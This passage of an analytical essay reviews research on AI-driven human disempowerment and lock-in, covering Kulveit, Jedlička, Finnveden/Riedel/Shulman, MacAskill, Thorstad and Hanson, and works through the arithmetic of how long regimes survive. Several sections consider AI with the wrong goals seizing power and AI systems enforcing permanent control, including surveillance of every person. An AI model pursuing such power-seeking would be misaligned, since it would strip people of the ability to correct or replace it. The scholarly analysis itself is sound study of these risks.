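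Their claim that dependence is practically irreversible looks overstated. They write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. They give two estimates of how long skill would take to climb from zero to half once people stopped using AI: about 2,000 time steps in one place and 78 in another. Solving their equation with their values gives about 92. If β is 0.05, people who delegate everything also take about 92 steps to lose 99 per cent of their skill. In this model, relearning is slow, but not much slower than forgetting. The greater obstacle to recovery is persuading people to stop delegating while AI remains better than they are.

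Regular practice helps somewhat in the simulations. When AI's ability is 0.9, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI nearly doubles their skill, from 0.16 to 0.31, but that is still very low.

Even a proven threshold for skill would not show whether people had lost influence, because people can control work they cannot do themselves. Shareholders, for example, can dismiss a chief executive whose job none of them could do. To keep influence, people need enough understanding to judge results and enough power to act on their judgement, and the model includes neither.

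### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh leave out most of what usually happens when a technology disrupts society. In their account, the feedback loops all make matters worse and hardly anyone fights back. He points to the Luddites, who smashed textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He expects AI, too, to set people whose livelihoods depend on it against people it has displaced.

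Expectations about AI could change the outcome. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. People who expect AI to take control might instead act early enough to prevent it. Jedlička says the expected approach of very powerful AI could cause a break in society, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. He also doubts that disempowerment would be as uniform as Kulveit and colleagues suggest, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently.

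His criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, protests and revolution, but mainly to explain why AI would weaken them. But his own examples do not show that resistance succeeds. As he concedes, the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and power looms and threshing machines spread anyway. Hollywood's writers did better in 2023, winning limits on the use of AI after a long strike, but the studios still needed them. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, and human influence could still decline gradually afterwards.

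National differences may not last either. Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries that limit AI to protect their citizens' influence will fall behind economically, and that power will concentrate in the countries where citizens have the least influence.

Jedlička admits that events could match the gradual account for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them. His alternative is therefore hard to test, since both a quiet decade and a riot would be consistent with it. He presents it as a way to widen the range of scenarios, not as a forecast.

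### Short openings in a long decline

A slow decline in human influence can also contain decisions that matter far more than the rest. Suppose a legislature abolishes the right to have a human review an AI system's decision about a pension or a visa. EU data-protection law has included a limited right of this kind since 2018. A few hundred legislators would vote on the abolition on a known date, and they could easily keep the right for serious cases.

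Abolishing appeals could also be hard to reverse. Appeals are one of the main ways outsiders learn how often a system makes mistakes, so abolishing them would remove much of the evidence for bringing them back. Reviewers would find other work, and after ten years hardly anyone would have experience hearing appeals. Abolition would therefore be a plausible critical juncture for the right of appeal, even though the wider loss of human influence had none.

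But the right to human review may gradually lose its effect before anyone votes on abolishing it. If reviewers have 30 seconds for each case and almost never overrule the AI, abolition would mostly formalize a loss that had already happened. The number of decisions reviewers overturned in the last few years before the vote would be good evidence of how much was still at stake.

Looking for such votes can also distract people from steadier work. America's aviation regulator recommends that airline pilots regularly fly by hand to keep the skill. This practice does some good every week, even though no single flight is decisive and the recommendation was not a turning point. Some of Kulveit and colleagues' proposals are similarly undramatic, such as measuring how many major business decisions AI makes and requiring AI systems to produce results that people can understand.

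They expect limits on AI to work mainly as stopgaps, because the more valuable AI becomes, the more a company gains by evading them. Limits also work poorly if only some countries adopt them. Steady work may therefore depend on laws and international agreements, which people make on particular dates. A sensible plan would start the steady work now and keep a list of the decisions that would be hardest to undo. Waiting for one of those decisions before acting would be a mistake if leverage is already falling.

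### How to tell a smooth decline from a series of junctures

The two accounts lead to different expectations about what researchers would find.

| What to examine | Smooth decline | Series of junctures |
|---|---|---|
| One agency's decisions over twenty years | The human share falls a little every year | The share is steady for years, then drops after a particular decision |
| Similar agencies that made different choices | They soon end up in much the same position | They remain different for decades |
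| Attempts to restore a human role | Each year they become slightly harder | They become much harder after one decision |
| Records of how officials decided | Nobody seriously considered an alternative | An alternative had support and narrowly lost |

National averages could make abrupt changes look gradual. Suppose 100 agencies each replace all their human reviewers in a single day, with ten different agencies doing so each year for a decade. The national share of decisions reviewed by people would fall steadily by ten percentage points a year.

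A sudden drop does not prove a juncture either, because it could be a tipping point. Park and colleagues suggest watching for signs that ecologists have found before some tipping points, such as slower recovery from disturbances. If an office needed an hour to resume work by hand after an AI failure in one year, a day the next year and a week the year after, a later collapse would probably have been building for some time. If recovery stayed quick until the office dismissed its last trained staff, that decision would explain the collapse much better.

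Most of the measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as AI's share of national income or the complexity of legislation, would show a trend but not its causes. To find out whether the trend contains critical junctures, researchers would also need records from individual agencies and companies showing when they removed a human role, who approved it and what alternatives they considered.

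## Would advanced AI make outcomes more permanent than those of past junctures?

Whether people lose control in a day or over several decades, the result is lock-in only if it lasts. The outcomes of past junctures have usually ended. Hungarian lords lost their peasants' unpaid labour in 1848, after just over three centuries, and Pinochet's dictatorship lasted less than seventeen years. People who expect AI to make outcomes far more permanent think it could remove the causes that ended earlier outcomes.

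*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives four kinds of reasons why past institutions did not last. Foreign powers intervene, as when Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war and ended after 12 years. Rulers age and die, and their successors may want something else. The pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of every Egyptian god but one, and after his death the old religion gradually came back. New technology changes what people believe, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finally, subjects or soldiers rebel.

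Autocratic regimes usually seem to survive their leader's natural death. The political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. Their Good Authority article, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, reports that the regime was still in power a year later in 87 per cent of cases, and five years later in 76 per cent. When leaders left in other ways, such as coups, revolts or term limits, only 32 per cent of regimes lasted another five years. The elite around a dead dictator usually has a lot to lose, so it unites behind a successor.

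However, a regime can survive its founder and still abandon his ideas. The Chinese Communist Party outlived Mao Zedong but dropped much of his economic programme. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist China and the Soviet Union.

### The arithmetic of lasting

Suppose an arrangement has a 1 per cent chance of ending in any given year. Its chance of surviving *t* years is 0.99 to the power *t*, which falls to one half after

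ln 2 ÷ (−ln 0.99) ≈ 69 years

This is the arrangement's half-life. If the yearly chance were 0.01 per cent, the half-life would be about 6,900 years.

| Chance of ending each year | Half-life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 10 years | practically zero |
| 1% | 69 years | 0.004% |
| 0.34% | 207 years | 3.5% |
| 0.01% | 6,900 years | 90% |
| 0.0001% | 693,000 years | 99.9% |

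Haywood reports in *Here today, gone tomorrow?* that the reigns of Chinese emperors between 221 BCE and 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of 10 years.

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, found that 168 empires lasted 298 years on average, and that their lifetimes were consistent with a constant yearly risk of ending, which would be about 0.34 per cent. If so, an old empire was as likely to end in a given year as a young one. Large empires weren't safe either, since those that lasted less than three centuries typically collapsed at about their greatest size.

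Unlike Ciliberti, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), which describes their sample of 324 states, mentions environmental damage and growing inequality as possible reasons. Ciliberti's study and theirs count different things, and Ciliberti treats every Chinese dynasty as a separate empire. But neither study found that states become steadily safer with age, which would be necessary for any to last for ever.

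The result also depends on the unit of analysis. No Chinese dynasty of the past two millennia lasted much more than 300 years, yet China had emperors for over 2,100 years, with some interruptions.

Removing most causes of collapse would not be enough for lock-in. If five causes each have a 0.2 per cent chance of ending an arrangement each year, the total annual risk is about 1 per cent. Eliminating four of them raises the arrangement's half-life only from 69 years to about 350. Anyone who predicts that AI could make an arrangement last millions of years has to show that AI could nearly eliminate every cause, including those nobody has thought of.

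### Preserving a goal

Finnveden and colleagues argue that advanced AI could make outcomes more permanent than those of past junctures. They assume AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, but they do not assume superintelligence. They claim only that extreme stability would be feasible, perhaps some time after such AI arrives, and leave open whether anyone would choose it.

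An institution would first need a detailed record of what it is for. Written texts leave a great deal out. Readers of the Bible can't reliably work out what its writers would have thought about a technology invented last year, and nobody can ask them. A stored AI system could answer such questions, especially if its designers had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with it. If scientists learn to copy a human brain into a computer, the institution's founders could even store their own minds.

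Copying would protect that record from damage. Suppose each copy of a single digital bit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping in a century. A computer that holds three copies and goes by the majority is wrong only if at least two of them flip:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

With eleven copies, the chance of a wrong majority is less than one in two billion. If the computer then repairs the faulty copies, errors do not build up from one century to the next. The calculation holds only if the copies fail independently. A meteor could destroy every copy in a single data centre, so the institution would have to keep copies in many places.

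An AI system's goals could change even if its data stay intact. The system has to keep learning to act well, and learning could alter its goals if they are not separate from the rest of its thinking. People's goals seem to change in this way. Finnveden and colleagues can't rule this out for AI, so they look for ways to catch it. In a hard case, the institution could start up a fresh copy of the original system and tell it only what it needs to know. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could "conjure up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton". The institution could also start many copies, describe the case differently to each and see whether they agree. It could regularly reset the systems that do the daily work to a tested state, and have less experienced copies check their decisions.

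A vote among copies of an AI system removes random errors but not errors the copies share. If a new argument persuades every copy that the original goal was a mistake, they will vote to abandon it. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a sufficiently cautious institution could keep its systems away from such arguments, and could even halt philosophy and technological progress.

All of this depends on solving the alignment problem, the problem of building AI that reliably pursues the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easy version. Human-level systems would be good enough, and their goals would not have to match their makers' exactly. An institution without serious competitors could also use slow and expensive methods to check them.

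### Staying dominant

Finally, the institution must survive enemies and disasters. Finnveden and colleagues assume it already has uncontested military and economic power, so their argument addresses whether it could stay dominant but not how it would gain that power.

Natural disasters pose little threat to a lasting outcome. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that one of them destroys humanity or permanently ends civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 this century. If that rate stayed constant, civilisation would have a half-life of nearly 700,000 years. AI systems should survive disasters better than people, because they can't catch diseases and could use nuclear power if dust blocked out the sun.

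Rebellion would also be much harder if loyal AI did every essential job. In the extreme case, an AI system could watch each person all the time. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times world economic output. If computing became 100 times cheaper, watching them would cost about $7 trillion a year, or just under $900 a person.

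Finnveden and colleagues doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. Preventing people from building extremely destructive weapons or leaving for space without permission might be enough. They worry most about hacking, because a single attack might do worldwide damage if power were very centralised.

They allow several exceptions. The institution could meet an equally strong alien civilisation, and it would eventually run out of usable energy. Some values can't last unchanged because they require openness to change. And if careful moral reasoning leads everyone to the same conclusions, institutions that keep reasoning will not preserve a wide variety of goals.

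Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a society could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could do so by standing still. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years, but the only probability they call fairly robust is "at least 20%". They consider the arguments about storage and dominance solid, but are less sure that AI could be loyal and stay loyal.

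### From lock-in to persistent path-dependence

In his 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill builds on earlier work but finds "lock-in" an awkward term because it suggests a state that nobody can leave. A dictator who could change his mind but never does would shape the future as much as one who couldn't. A society could also be set on a course in which conditions keep changing, such as an endless cycle of boom and bust.

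He prefers to ask whether an event has persistent path-dependent effects. To qualify, history must have been able to go another way easily, and the effects must last for a meaningful share of civilisation's future and change how good we should expect that future to be. For example, it might matter permanently whether the United States or China came to dominate the world after AGI, even if the winner's system of government later changed greatly. On this view, lock-in is a strong form of path dependence, with no sharp line between the two.

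MacAskill's first mechanism is the AGI-enforced institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe. He adds that two rival countries could use AI to enforce a treaty, if each could verify that the other's military and police systems would obey the treaty.

Very long lives could also make outcomes more permanent. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had copied his mind into computers and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A longer life alone would probably matter less than the copies, because rivals remove many dictators before they die of old age. Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. They also point out that copies of one person could come into conflict, because each would care about its own happiness.

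People may also be able to design the beings who come after them, most of whom would probably be AI. A dictator would not need to watch citizens designed to like him. People in a democracy could also make their values permanent by giving every new mind the moral views of the day. Moral progress may depend on new generations disagreeing with their elders, and this would remove that disagreement. Adults could also change themselves, as a religious zealot might by choosing to become incapable of doubt.

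Space settlement could fix the distribution of power even if nobody intended it. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. Those owners might acquire them by arriving first, by buying them at auction, or through an agreed system of shares. MacAskill thinks settlement could happen surprisingly soon after AI speeds up industry. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

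He concedes that defenders' advantages have always been temporary on Earth. Castles and trenches worked until attackers found better weapons. For the first distribution of stars to last, defence would have to stay easier than attack until there was nothing new left to invent, and whether it would is very hard to predict. Even if ownership were permanent, what the owners or their heirs wanted could still change. If defence does keep its advantage, though, a treaty on who may claim which stars would have enormous temporal leverage.

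### Lock-in escape velocity

Permanence could come in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government that is very likely to keep power for 10 years, uses those years to secure another 20, and then uses the 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be achievable.

Suppose a government has a 5 per cent chance of losing power in each period, and that the first period lasts a decade and each later one is twice as long as the one before. Seventeen periods cover about 1.3 million years, and the chance of surviving all of them is 0.95¹⁷, or about 42 per cent. If the yearly risk had stayed at its first-decade level, the government's half-life would have been only 135 years.

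As in the example of slavery, even this government would eventually fall unless its risk per period also shrank. At a constant risk of 5 per cent per period, its chance of still being in power after 27 periods, or 1.3 billion years, would be 25 per cent. If the risk instead halved each period, the government would have about a 90 per cent chance of never losing power.

Past rulers also used the power they had to secure more, but in Ciliberti's data empires did not become safer as they aged. The argument that AI would make outcomes more permanent therefore depends on AI giving rulers means of control that earlier ones lacked. If it did, opponents would have their best chance early, when the yearly risk to the government would be highest.

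MacAskill suggests that the American Founders may turn out to have succeeded in making their values last. Their constitution, written in the 1780s, has helped liberal values survive for more than two centuries. If the United States were first to build superintelligence and based AGI-enforced institutions on those values, AI could make the Founders' influence last extremely long.

### What "about a third" means

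MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread around their average.

Two very different centuries would fit that number. In one, events have a one-in-three chance of settling the outcome completely and otherwise change nothing. In the other, events are certain to move the odds from 50–50 to about 79–21 in one direction or the other, without settling the outcome. MacAskill's estimate therefore does not imply a one-in-three chance of permanent dictatorship.

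The answer is a personal judgement and depends heavily on when AI arrives. William MacAskill's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, published by Forethought, puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at "over 1 in 3". His earlier argument that we probably don't live at the hinge of history is a reason to be cautious about such estimates.

### If alignment fails or rules run out

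Using AI to enforce a constitution for a million years requires AI that is reliably loyal. If nobody can build it, Finnveden and colleagues argue, human politics would still probably not go on as before, because AI with the wrong goals would probably end up ruling the world unless people agreed not to build such systems. MacAskill adds that this AI would probably build a growing civilisation of its own, so the effects would still persist.

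Their reply assumes that AI with the wrong goals would try to take power, usually on the grounds that power is useful for almost any goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that none of the leading defences of this idea supports a version strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity. If this is right, AI might be too unreliable to guard a constitution and yet not be inclined to overthrow it. A regime that relied on AI might then be no more stable than one that relied on human officials.

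Even loyal AI would face cases that its makers never considered. Suppose a constitution gives every person one vote, and somebody makes a million digital copies of himself. Fresh copies of the original AI judge could consider how to apply the rule, but their answer might depend on how the case was described to them. Finnveden and colleagues admit that some arbitrariness would remain. They also describe an institution that aims to stay in power, obey its citizens and avoid influencing their opinions. If a new technology made the citizens want to replace it, the institution would have to give up one of those aims.

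An institution could avoid many of the problems that unforeseen cases create by banning whatever causes them, such as copying a person. Unforeseen cases therefore do not prevent all lock-in, but they make some arrangements easier to preserve than others. A simple prohibition or a society that refuses to change would probably last longer than a complicated democracy, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to make a good arrangement permanent.

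### Faster change and rival powers

AI could speed up the wars, inventions and political movements that bring governments down. If everything happened 100 times faster, an arrangement with a 1 per cent chance of ending each year would have a 63 per cent chance, and its half-life would fall from 69 years to about eight months.

Finnveden and colleagues see this acceleration as a reason to expect lock-in. Leaders who wanted to be safe for another 50 years would need institutions that could survive 5,000 years' worth of ordinary change. Once they had built those, making them even more stable might take little extra effort. This explains why leaders would want stability, but not how they would achieve it in time. AI could make governments shorter-lived for a while, and the one that lasted might just be whichever was in power when the upheaval ended.

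Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that a single power would take over, because he doubts that one AI system could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest. He adds that even a lasting world power would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so nothing would last for ever. This second point matters little for most purposes, since a billion years is about 200,000 times as long as recorded history.

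His doubt about a takeover is more serious. MacAskill replies that rivals could also reach a permanent settlement, through treaties enforced by AI or because none could successfully attack another. But a settlement among several powers has more ways to break down. If it needs ten countries to cooperate and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaving in a given year, it has about a 1 per cent chance of breaking down each year and a half-life of about 69 years. A reader of Forethought's summary also asked whether long-lived powers with different values would compete until natural selection determined which survived. Finnveden and colleagues think this matters less if AI can pursue any goal equally well, because no set of values would then have a built-in advantage.

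### Slow diffusion and the lack of a precedent

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through the economy. If they are right, legislators and courts would have much longer to respond. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, points out that printing, industrialisation and the internet were all disruptive, yet societies eventually learned to govern each. He thinks AI will probably follow the same pattern in most respects, but he doesn't rule out an extreme outcome.

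Slow diffusion of AI would be evidence against MacAskill's estimate for this century, but it wouldn't show that an arrangement would be less durable once AI held it in place. An army could also automate well before most offices and hospitals, and the army matters more for a seizure of power.

No regime in history has come close to being permanent. MacAskill argues that one still could be, comparing history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins even though the ball always settles. People have never been able to overcome foreign rivals, disloyal soldiers and ageing all at once, so the past is weak evidence about what would happen if they could.

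That is a reasonable reply, but it also means nobody can test the claim in time. To be 95 per cent confident that a type of regime has less than a 0.01 per cent chance of ending each year, researchers would have to observe a combined 30,000 years of such regimes without a failure, such as ten regimes lasting 3,000 years each. Until then, confidence has to come from theoretical arguments, which could easily overlook a cause of collapse that no earlier regime lasted long enough to face.

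### Possible, likely, and how long

The case that AI could make extreme stability feasible is fairly good, though its most important part, whether AI would stay loyal while it learned, is also the least certain. For extreme stability to be likely, somebody would also have to gain enough power, or a group of rivals would have to reach an agreement, and they would have to want a result that they could not later change. Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody might want that, and they consider getting different groups to agree a bigger obstacle than the cost.

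They also argue, reversing the half-life calculation, that if the world has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it never leaves, it will eventually enter one. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of this happening within 1,000 years is 63 per cent. The argument assumes that such states exist and that the yearly chance does not fall towards zero. It gives little reason to expect lock-in in this century rather than a later one.

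An arrangement could last for centuries under much weaker assumptions than it would need to last a million years. For an even chance of lasting 500 years, a regime would need a yearly risk of collapse about 2.4 times lower than that of Ciliberti's empires. For a million years, the risk would have to be about 4,800 times lower. An automated army alone might plausibly achieve the smaller reduction, since it would make coups and revolts much harder. The larger reduction would require nearly everything in Finnveden and colleagues' argument to be correct.

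A period can count as a critical juncture even if the arrangement it produces lasts less than a million years. If decisions made over five years fixed who controls the most powerful AI systems for the next 500 years, the effect would last 100 times as long as the juncture.
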